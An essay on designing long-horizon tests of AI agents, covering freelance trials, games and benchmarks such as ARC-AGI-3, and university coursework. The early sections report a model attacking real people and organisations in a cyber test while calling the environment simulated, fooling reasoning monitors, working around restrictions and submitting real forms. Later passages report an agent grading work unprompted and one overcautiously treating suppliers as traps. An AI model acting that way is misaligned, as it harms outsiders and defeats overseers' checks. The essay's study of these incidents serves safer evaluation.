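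According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers ran a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. They deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. GitHub confirmed that some of these actions broke its terms of service. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, of the 43 it took part in.

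Researchers at the institute then recreated the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

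Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

These figures don't measure how often an agent drawing floor plans would harm somebody. The UK tests involved hacking with safeguards off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. But Anthropic's October cases included ordinary work such as filling in forms and looking up data, and many of them also began with unclear or impossible tasks. Freelance clients regularly create such tasks by forgetting a file or sending a broken link.

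The incidents also make agency harder to measure. Testers are looking partly for persistence, but Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic attributes most of its cases to persistence, with Claude working around a restriction when it should have stopped. A test that rewards only finished jobs would reward this too. Testers can include a few jobs that nobody can finish within the rules, such as a plan that needs a measurement from a locked file, and give full marks to an agent that explains the problem and asks the client what to do. They should run these jobs offline, because such jobs are the most likely to lead an agent to break the rules.

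### Replicas, actors and human approval

A tester can protect outsiders by replacing the websites, replacing the clients, or putting a person between the agent and the world. Each method makes the test less realistic in a different way.

| Design | Protection | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of websites | Mistakes stay inside the copy | Changing pages, unexpected search results and real strangers |
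| Paid actors as clients | Clients have consented and lose nothing if the work is bad | A real need for the work and a real choice about whether to pay |
| Human approval of outgoing actions | A person can stop a harmful message, payment or form | Speed, and some of the agent's independence |

Giving an agent a practice copy of a website doesn't prevent harm if the agent can still reach the real site. In one of Anthropic's October cases, a research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it. The tester therefore has to block the real site at the network level, regardless of the agent's instructions.

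Actors playing clients can change their minds and complain in the same way for every agent. But an actor who doesn't live in the flat may never notice that the sofa doesn't fit. A compromise is to recruit people who really need floor plans, pay for the plans on their behalf, and have a professional ready to replace bad work. These clients would be less demanding than ones spending their own money, but they would have a reason to check the measurements.

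Human approval suits actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing an article or paying a supplier. Epoch AI's staff member effectively did this by watching the cursor near the publish button. Approving every message would be impractical in a test as long as Vending-Bench, because 3,000 to 6,000 messages at 20 seconds each would take 17 to 33 hours, and the person would probably stop reading carefully well before the end.

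The person approving actions can also help the agent without meaning to. If they correct a price before sending a quote, the client sees their judgement instead of the agent's. It is better to let them only approve or block actions, and to report how many they blocked. An agent that completes 20 jobs after a person has blocked five harmful messages is not ready to work alone.

Automatic blocking is faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its newer safeguards blocked all the October cases, but this doesn't show how well they would handle new kinds of behaviour.

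Such systems should not trust the agent's own explanation too much. In a September 2026 analysis of earlier incidents, Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed one attack by Mythos 5 because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

All of these protections can make a model suspect that it is being tested. It might notice that a website has no recent news, or that a client answers at exactly the same speed every time. Such suspicion is already common in tests of behaviour. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

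A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would with real clients, or it might behave worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In simulated copies of an earlier incident, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be safer on the real internet than these figures suggest, but Mythos 5 had also said its environment was simulated during an attack on real systems.

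Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behaved better in their later replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Only improved training would protect real clients in a freelance trial. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour in a replica is weaker evidence, so an agent that passes there should still start with a few consenting clients and a person approving what it sends.

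## Testing agents on video games played from the screen

Video games avoid much of the trouble of testing agents on live work, because an agent that plays badly harms no clients or strangers and a tester can restart the same game as often as the budget allows. The tester can also tell clearly when an agent has finished a game, and finishing can take a long series of choices that depend on earlier ones. For example, a Pokémon player who wastes money on the wrong items may not face the consequences until a battle several hours later.

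An agent playing "from pixels" receives only images of the screen and responds only with key presses or mouse movements. To leave the first room in *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, the agent has to find the character, see that the door is at the bottom, and line the character up with it. Models that tried this in 2025 recognised the door but kept pressing "down" wherever the character was standing.

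*AI GameStore* builds on the early case for testing agents on many unfamiliar games by arguing for sampling games that people enjoy, whereas most of the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula would make games that nobody wants to play. People design games as small versions of real activities, such as planning a campaign or dealing with rivals, so a broad sample of games they enjoy should call on most human skills.

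### Real time, pauses and checkpoints

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on ten games from the 1990s, including *Doom II*, *Civilization* and *Pokémon Crystal*. The agent gets the raw picture, a short description of the aim and the controls, and a scratchpad for notes. The rules forbid hints, markings on the screen and information from the game's memory. The agent may restart after losing, but the testers end a run that has stopped making progress.

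Most of the games run in real time, which is hard for a slow model because an enemy can move before the model shoots. Zhang and colleagues therefore made versions of three games that pause until the model responds. In *Kirby's Dream Land*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the first checkpoint only when the game paused. Neither got any further, and no model reached the first checkpoint of *Doom II* or *Link's Awakening* in either version, so slow reactions were only part of the problem. A tester who runs both versions can tell whether an agent needs to respond faster or choose better actions.

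To measure progress automatically, the researchers took walkthrough videos from YouTube and saved the picture at the end of each level as a checkpoint. Software converts each picture into a short string of bits, so that similar pictures get similar strings. It does the same with every frame the agent sees and counts the bits that differ from each checkpoint's string. If few enough differ, the agent has reached that checkpoint, and its score is the percentage of the video that comes before it. An agent that reaches a checkpoint six minutes into a two-hour walkthrough scores 5%.

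This method takes few resources and doesn't need access to the game's code, but it doesn't measure progress between checkpoints. An agent that never leaves the title screen and one that loses just before the end of the first level both score 0%. The share of the video is also a rough measure of difficulty, because ten minutes of walking count as much as ten minutes of fighting.

The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.48% by reaching one checkpoint in one of the ten games. Each model played each game only once, which is too few runs to rank the models, but all of them scored close to zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash spent all its ammunition in *Doom II* on an enemy that was already dead. GPT-4o overwrote its notes about where it had been, then walked back and forth between the same areas.

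One of the researchers also tested the interface by playing three simple practice games through it, seeing the same frames and typing the same commands as the agents. The researcher completed all three, but the agents failed most of them. This check takes an afternoon at most and rules out the possibility that the interface made these games unplayable.

Three of the ten games are secret and run on a private server, so developers can't tune an agent to them. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides to almost every video game are online. A model may have learned a secret game's walkthrough in training even if the model's developers don't know which game it is.

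### How much help the Pokémon players had

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* on a public livestream at about the time it failed to reach the first checkpoint of the very similar *Pokémon Crystal* in VideoGameBench. An independent developer known as Joel Z had built the stream's harness, which did several parts of the job for the model. It marked walkable tiles, mapped explored areas using data from the game's memory, and supplied tools for finding routes.

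These aids change what the test measures. In a cave with several floors, a player has to remember which passages they have tried. A map that fills itself in removes most of that work, and the marked tiles remove the need to tell a wall from a path. Joel Z also changed the harness and instructions during the run, and at one point told the model to stay on a particular floor. A run like this shows that the model could finish the game with that help, but it doesn't count as unaided play.

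| Model | Game | What the harness supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | *Pokémon Red* | Screen images, notes, and tools for pressing buttons and moving around | Three of eight gym badges when Anthropic announced the model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | *Pokémon Blue* | Marked tiles, a map from game memory, route-finding tools and hints | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | *Pokémon FireRed* | Vision only | Finished |
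| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | *Pokémon FireRed* | Screenshots | Finished |

The first complete run took 813 hours, according to Google's report on Gemini 2.5. A second run with a revised harness took about half as long. A child can finish the game in a few dozen hours, so reporting only that the agent finished would greatly overstate its ability.

By 2026, models no longer needed a map read from the game's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Fable 5 result comes from Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. "Vision only" describes what the model could see of the game, and the harness may still keep notes or summarise earlier play. To measure how much each aid contributes, a tester could run the same model with screenshots alone, then add notes, then a map, without changing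 the harness during a run.

Even a Pokémon run from screenshots alone wouldn't show that a model can learn a new game, because the internet is full of Pokémon guides it could have trained on. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training cutoff. OpenAI reports that the model beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges. However, its training data probably covered the original *Slay the Spire*, and sequels tend to keep most of the rules.

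### Rebuilt games and a $10,000 prize

AI GameStore deals with prior knowledge by rebuilding popular games. It sampled 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store and Steam and kept 100 that suited short sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each, and people played these versions and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to produce, so the supply is almost unlimited. AI GameStore keeps 90% of the games private.

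The study compared seven models with 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. The harness paused the game every second so that the model could choose its next moves. The best model got 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

The 8.5% is easy to misread because it is a geometric mean, which can hide large differences between games. Human level is set at 100 and the lowest possible score on any game is 1, so an agent that matched people on half the games and made no progress on the rest would score √(100 × 1) = 10. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games, and usually scored between 10% and 30% of the human level on the others. They did worst on games that needed memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. These models are from late 2025, and two minutes is too short to count as a long-horizon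 task.

The programmer who blogs as vjeux has taken almost the opposite approach, offering $10,000 for one complete victory in one little-known game. *Gambonanza* is a turn-based game inspired by chess, with an element of chance and no time limit. vjeux won in about two hours on a first casual attempt. The agent may only read the screen and use the mouse. Nobody may help once the game starts, and the attempt fails if the game exits.

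The agent may write and run code. It may search the web for how to build a chess program, but not for how to beat *Gambonanza*. Entrants must submit the win screen, all the agent's conversations, its code and prompts, and a record of the winning run. If guides to the game end up in training data, vjeux can switch to a similar game.

This is a good design for a small budget, because the submitted record lets a judge check for hints and hidden help. Its weakness is that entrants don't have to report failed attempts. An agent that wins 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of winning at least once in 22 attempts, and its entry would look the same as one from an agent that always wins. A tester could fix this by asking for ten attempts, registered in advance. The rules should also state whether the agent can lose and start again without closing the game.

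### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests agents on new games and measures how quickly they learn them. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, set up its own studio to make 135 small puzzle games. It published 25 and keeps the rest private.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move, or click on a cell. It isn't told what the keys do, which object it controls or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers, and nothing moves until the agent acts. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Except on some easy opening levels, random play wins at most once in 10,000 attempts.

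In ARC-AGI-3, people see a coloured picture, while models receive each frame as text, with a number for each cell's colour. The models therefore aren't strictly playing from pixels. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*, suggests that reading the grid is the main difficulty. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a specially built harness. But such a harness may do some of the reading for the model, so this result doesn't settle the question.

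The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. So some people could finish each game, but many couldn't. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

For each completed level, the score is:

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h, the human baseline, is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Scores are capped, but an agent can still earn a small bonus for beating the baseline. To limit costs, the testers stop an agent when it reaches five times the baseline.

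Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level. An agent completes the first level in 20 actions and the next two in 40 each, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%

It has finished three of the five levels, but a reader who saw only "15%" might imagine that it had barely started.

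The formula doesn't count computation, so an agent can calculate for an hour before each move without lowering its score. The score measures only how much experience of the game the agent needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of one run at $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 private games used to test commercial models. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

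### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. These are some of the results since then, all on private games:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
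| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores appear in two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and its run cost $4,100.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI investigated this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The model reasons privately before it answers, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew beyond 175,000 characters. A person in this position would have to work out the game again before each move from a list of their past moves.

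OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises the older part of a long conversation. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The adapted harness that ARC Prize introduced in September has the same two features and uses the memory system each provider has built for its models.

With it, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. With the standard harness, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Evidently, the games were hard for this model mostly because it had to write down everything it would need to know later.

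ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it gives every model the same simple interface and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. This is reasonable for comparing how well models choose what to write down. For comparing models with people, the adapted harness seems fairer, because the human testers didn't forget their thoughts after every move and the harness contains no advice about the games. In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

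Scores from different harnesses can't be compared directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for promoting GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% gives a rise of 92 points, but the rise on the standard harness was 55 points.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the standard harness but lost by about two on the adapted one. The two-point gap means little because a single game is worth 1.8 points. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. A reader who remembered only Fable's 79% would think Gemini was far ahead.

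### Training for the type of game

Keeping games private stops models from memorising the solutions, but developers can still train them on similar games. The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles, which also used grids of coloured cells. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct colours, although the instructions mentioned neither colours nor the name of the test. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions.

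Claude Opus 5 may have benefited from something similar. Anthropic developed it after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and it scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared this score with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less over Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but ARC Prize credited better reasoning, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

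Harnesses can also include preparation for particular games. Researchers used three of the public games to build a harness that suited some of the others but not all. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a more general method called Schema. The model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program's predictions against what happened, and uses the program to plan.

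This is close to what a good scientist would do, and it works on very different games. But Zeng and colleagues used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average. They also used only the public games, which are easier than the private ones. The foundation never puts public scores on its official leaderboard, and to show that they are weak evidence, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

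A tester who wants to rule out practice needs games in a format that developers haven't seen; new levels or rules in a known format aren't enough. Developers know the format once the first results come out, so results from the first models tested on it are the least likely to reflect practice.

### From games to work

Several skills used in these games would also help an agent at work. An agent using an unfamiliar drawing program has to find out what the buttons do, much as it would in ARC-AGI-3. It also has to keep track of what it has tried, plan several steps ahead, and notice when a plan is failing. Playing from pixels requires the same precise clicking and dragging as using ordinary software. In the practice games from VideoGameBench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could click on every target but could drag only one marker in ten along a path, a weakness that would also keep it from drawing a usable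 floor plan.

Finding out what a client wants differs from finding out how to win a game, even one without instructions, because the feedback can come much later. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that guesses the goal correctly moves to the next level at once, whereas a freelancer who misunderstands what a client means by a "clean" plan may not find out until the client rejects it. Games also rarely contain irrelevant material, because designers remove whatever would bore or confuse the player.

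Hu and colleagues' *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests models on well-known games such as *Tetris* and *Super Mario Bros*. They compared 13 models' game scores with their results on other benchmarks and found that each game drew on a different mix of abilities. They also trained a model on a single game, and it got better at games it hadn't practised and at planning tasks outside games. The training result is more persuasive than the correlations, because newer models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate. However, the planning tasks have definite answers, so the study supports a transfer of planning skills but not of the judgement that a client pays for.

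The latest models can score well on games and still fall short at practical work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness, yet Hong found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. Every, a company of about 30 people, tried the model on its own work. None of the testers switched to it, and staff found that it stopped too early when building complete programs. Fable 5.2 did badly at running Andon Labs' simulated vending machine, where it treated suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps and paid 40% more for its stock.

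These cases show that mastering short, unfamiliar games isn't enough for professional work. Training on games may still help, since the same models might have done even worse without it. To test this, a developer could train two copies of one model for the same amount of time, one on games and the other on something unrelated, and compare how well they complete the same freelance projects.

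## Testing agents on university courses and whole degrees

A university degree takes far longer than a game or a freelance project. In *Completing A Computer Science Degree On Coursera*, published in July 2026, Lex (2026) describes signing up for a remote bachelor's degree in September 2022. An agent taking such a degree would have to choose courses in a workable order, hand in assignments on time, sit exams and finish a large project.

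Researchers have so far tested parts of this. Some gave a model old exam questions, others gave it every assignment in a single course, and one group built a simulated campus. Students have also been sending agents into real online courses.

### Old exam questions

The easiest method is to collect questions a university has already used and give them to a model one at a time. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) did this with 5,579 questions from exams, assignments and exercise sessions in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. These courses made up between 33% and 66% of the required courses in each of nine programmes. About 62% of the questions were multiple choice. GPT-4 answered every question eight times, using a different style of prompt each time.

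In EPFL's *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), GPT-4 scored 65.8% when the researchers took the most common of the eight answers to each question, and 85.1% when they counted a question as correct if any of the eight was right. The paper presents the higher figure as what a student with some knowledge of the subject could achieve. But that figure overestimates what an agent could do alone, because an agent has to choose one answer to submit. Someone guessing at random eight times on a question with four options would get it right at least once 90% of the time.

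Students usually have to pass every required course, so an average can hide the failures that would stop them from graduating. These are the shares of the sampled courses that GPT-4 would have passed in four of the programmes, depending on the pass mark:

| Programme | Pass mark 50% | Pass mark 60% | Pass mark 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Physics bachelor's | 100% | 56% | 33% |
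| Computer science bachelor's | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| Computer science master's | 100% | 83% | 50% |

GPT-4 passed every sampled course in three of the nine programmes when the pass mark was 50%, but in none when it was 60%. Borges and colleagues left out projects and used GPT-4 to mark the open answers, which it did slightly more generously than people.

These results are out of date. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and EPFL noted in 2024 that newer models would already do better. In August 2026 a committee of students, staff and faculty at MIT (2026) concluded that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs and programs. This is the committee's judgement, not a measured pass rate, and a credible answer may still get a mediocre grade. But it suggests that testers would learn little from more ordinary written questions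 and should concentrate on the rest of what a degree involves.

### A whole course, with people running the errands

Testing a whole course adds projects and a final grade. According to *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering* (2023), researchers tested early versions of ChatGPT this way. It narrowly passed an introductory physics course and got a B- in functional programming. It couldn't pass an introductory computer engineering course because it couldn't process images and had difficulty with hands-on labs.

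*The Lazy Student's Dream*, by Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, describes a more thorough test at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in autumn 2024. The researchers used the free version of ChatGPT to do all the work for a third-year course on aerospace control systems. There were roughly 115 pieces of work, including 92 homework questions, two midterm exams, three programming projects and a final exam.

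| Part of the course | Weight | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 50% | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 30% | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 100% | 82.24% | 84.99% |

The weights in the table come from a calculation: they are the ones that turn the separate scores into both of the overall scores.

ChatGPT did better than the class in exams but much worse on projects. Its programs had the basic functions right, but they handled errors poorly and their parts didn't work together well. Its reports contained unnecessary jargon and very precise figures with no justification. ChatGPT's B depended on how much the projects counted. If they had been worth 60% of the grade, with homework and exams worth 20% each, ChatGPT would have scored about 75% and the class about 84%. Testers comparing agents across courses should publish the scores for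 each kind of work, because teachers weight them differently.

The exams were also unusually predictable. Part of the final consisted of homework problems with new numbers, and most of the rest came from the midterms with small changes. A final with unfamiliar problems might have been harder for both ChatGPT and the students.

People copied each question into ChatGPT, picked out the relevant lecture notes, and put the answers into the required format. On homework, they also passed on the course software's feedback about which answers were wrong so that ChatGPT could try again. Larson (2025) reported in *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost* that the course had no team assignments. The study shows that a 2024 chatbot could do most of the work when somebody gave it the right question at the right time, but it provides no evidence that ChatGPT would have noticed that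 a project was due.

### Agents in live online courses

An agent that can use a web browser can run these errands itself. In 2024 David Wiley, who works in educational technology, argued in *An “AI Student Agent” Takes an Asynchronous Online Course* that the technology already existed for an agent to log in to a course site, check the calendar, read the materials, write in the discussion forum and take the quizzes. Wiley tried a basic version and estimated that running it would cost well over $100 per course, or more than $4,000 for the 40 courses in a typical American degree. Wiley expected the price to fall and thought such agents would very probably exist by autumn 2025.

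The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes several demonstrations in Canvas, a course site that many universities use. In Wiley's own demonstration, OpenAI's agent logged in, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. In another case, an AI browser called Comet reportedly logged in and began grading students' work, although nobody had asked it to. An agent that acts unprompted may not be pursuing the user's aim, so a tester has to check what it started and why.

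In February 2026 a company called Companion launched an agent called Einstein. 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* reported the company's claims that Einstein would attend lectures, write papers, take tests and join discussions on a student's behalf. According to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026), the company toned down its marketing after a backlash, then took Einstein offline on 26 February, days after the launch. The company's chief executive said it had received a legal demand from the agency that licenses Albert Einstein's name.

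The best evidence that Einstein worked comes from a journalist who enrolled in a free, self-paced introduction to statistics and had the agent take it. The agent completed all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour and finished with a perfect score, though it took one quiz 15 times. The journalist had barely read the course website, so the agent evidently did the coursework.

The course site checked the quiz answers, but the journalist describes no identity check, supervised exam, human marker, project or fixed deadline. The retries also matter because, as with the *Gambonanza* prize, even an agent that usually fails can succeed if it tries often enough. Testers should record the first attempt at every quiz and find out whether the site reveals the answers after a failure. Models' training data also covers introductory statistics very well, so a perfect score doesn't show that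 Einstein learned anything from the eight modules.

Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, suspected that Einstein was hastily built on top of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone could run. If so, the same ability was still available after Einstein was taken offline. In August 2026, a New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express as *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*, reported that students could hand a whole semester's work to agents. Several companies that run course sites said they had no fail-safe way to block them. Such reports can't provide a pass rate, because nobody knows how many agents tried, how many failed, or how much the students helped.

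### StuLife: a simulated term

A simulation can give an agent a timetable and other obligations without deceiving teachers or classmates. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced StuLife, which simulates one university term with 1,284 tasks.

In the 486 classroom tasks, the agent studies the university's rules and takes eight courses, with lectures and questions each week. Another 638 tasks cover daily life on campus, such as finding buildings, choosing courses, emailing an adviser, booking library seats and joining a club. The remaining 160 tasks are exam questions, split evenly between a midterm in week 10 and a final. The agent must remember its schedule and be in the right classroom at the right time for lectures and the midterm, but it can take the final online.

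StuLife's main score, StuGPA, is out of 100:

| Component | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 50 | Correct answers in the midterm and final |
| Class performance | 30 | Attendance, whether or not the agent's answers in class are right |
| Campus life | 20 | The adviser's tasks (8), club activities (6) and personal responsibility (6) |

People scored 85.24. The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.90, followed by Grok 4 with 17.38. GPT-5 succeeded at 4.7% of the tasks it had to start by itself according to its schedule, compared with 88.1% for people.

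GPT-5 got 27 of the 160 exam questions right, about 17%, which looks very low beside GPT-4's 66% on EPFL's questions. This may be partly because GPT-5 missed exams. But even if it missed the whole midterm, it got only about a third of the 80 questions in the final right. Another AI model wrote the lectures and questions specially for StuLife, so general knowledge may also have helped less than it would at a real university.

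The scoring has some odd effects. An agent that attended every class and learned nothing would get 30 points, far more than GPT-5 did. The personal responsibility score starts at six and falls when the agent wastes a library booking or misses a meeting it scheduled, so an agent that never booked or scheduled anything would apparently keep all six points.

The scaffold matters here too. Cai and colleagues found that agents did better with prompts to act proactively and with added memory. A calendar that alerts the agent before each class could raise attendance sharply without any change to the model. Students use calendars, so this seems fair as long as the agent enters the dates itself, because otherwise the tester is managing the deadlines.

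GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so 17.90 probably underestimates what current models could do. *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) used StuLife to compare ways for agents to store and retrieve their experience, but mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose results don't show how well today's best agents would do. A tester could learn a lot by running a current model through StuLife with and without a memory that it manages itself.

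Even a high score on StuLife would leave much of a degree untested. It lasts one term, and its courses consist of readings, lectures and questions with definite answers. A real degree takes several more years and also includes long essays, team projects and laboratory work.

### Designing a test of a whole degree

Robbins follows an imaginary student, Claude, from application to diploma. The scenario is useful for designing a real test because it includes the stages where Claude would need luck or special treatment.

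| Stage | In Robbins' scenario | In a controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Claude invents a background and keeps applying until somebody accepts it | The university skips this stage |
| Identity | Claude registers despite having no legal identity or address | The university creates an account labelled as an AI's |
| General courses | Claude takes online courses with no live classes | The agent takes the university's normal mix, with supervised exams |
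| Adviser | Claude persuades an adviser to meet only online | The adviser answers questions but doesn't manage the agent |
| Laboratory work | The university accepts simulations or waives the work | A technician carries out the agent's instructions |
| Final project | A committee approves Claude's thesis | Examiners also question the agent about its work |
| Graduation | The trustees confer a degree | The university publishes the grades and awards no degree |

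Claude takes 40 three-credit courses, for the usual American total of 120 credits. At eight courses a term, this takes five terms, though Robbins thinks Claude could easily do all 40 in a year.

Claude avoids subjects such as nursing, dance and laboratory science. If an agent can choose the courses with the least supervision, passing them means less, even though human students also choose courses that suit them. The tester should fix the programme and required courses in advance, then let the agent choose its electives and the order of all its courses. Computer science is a sensible first choice because most of the work is digital. The result should include anything the university waives, for example "38 courses passed, two waived".

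Applications to selective universities ask about the applicant's life and character. An agent would have to invent the answers, so the admission stage would mostly test whether it could lie convincingly. Leaving this stage out loses little, because the courses give much better evidence of whether the agent can do the work.

An agent that took a four-year degree in real time would be obsolete long before it graduated. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in little more than a year. If the tester switched to newer models along the way, nobody could tell whether the agent's grades improved because it had learned or because the model had changed.

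The university can avoid this by replaying recorded courses on a compressed calendar, so that a week of term lasts a few hours while assignments from several courses still overlap. This probably keeps most of the difficulty, because agents lose track of a deadline when a lot of other work comes in between, regardless of how much time has passed. A few courses should still run at normal speed, since classmates and teachers can't work faster.

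**Exams.** For human students, the University of Missouri System recommends monitoring online tests with software and giving tests on paper in classes that meet in person. An invigilator can run an agent on a computer with no internet access and give it whatever materials the students are allowed. The agent's own notes need a separate rule, because an agent that had saved the entire textbook to its memory files would effectively be taking a closed-book exam with the book open. The tester can limit the size of these notes, or run the exam with and without them and report both grades.

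Short exams also don't measure what an agent can do over several weeks. MIT's committee warns that time limits reduce how much thought students can put into their work. It suggests oral exams, portfolios of a semester's work, and assignments that students discuss afterwards in class. These would also work for agents. An examiner could ask an agent why it chose a particular database design in week four, then compare the answer with the log of what it did.

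**Group work.** The agent's teammates must have agreed to work with an AI, and their grades shouldn't suffer if it does badly. The MIT committee recommends weekly check-ins on group projects, with marks for both individual and collaborative contributions. This test needs individual marks because an agent could otherwise pass a software project in which its teammates did all the work.

For laboratory work, a technician can carry out the agent's written instructions exactly. If the agent writes "heat gently", the technician should ask for a temperature instead of choosing a sensible one. Otherwise the agent's grade will partly reflect the technician's experience.

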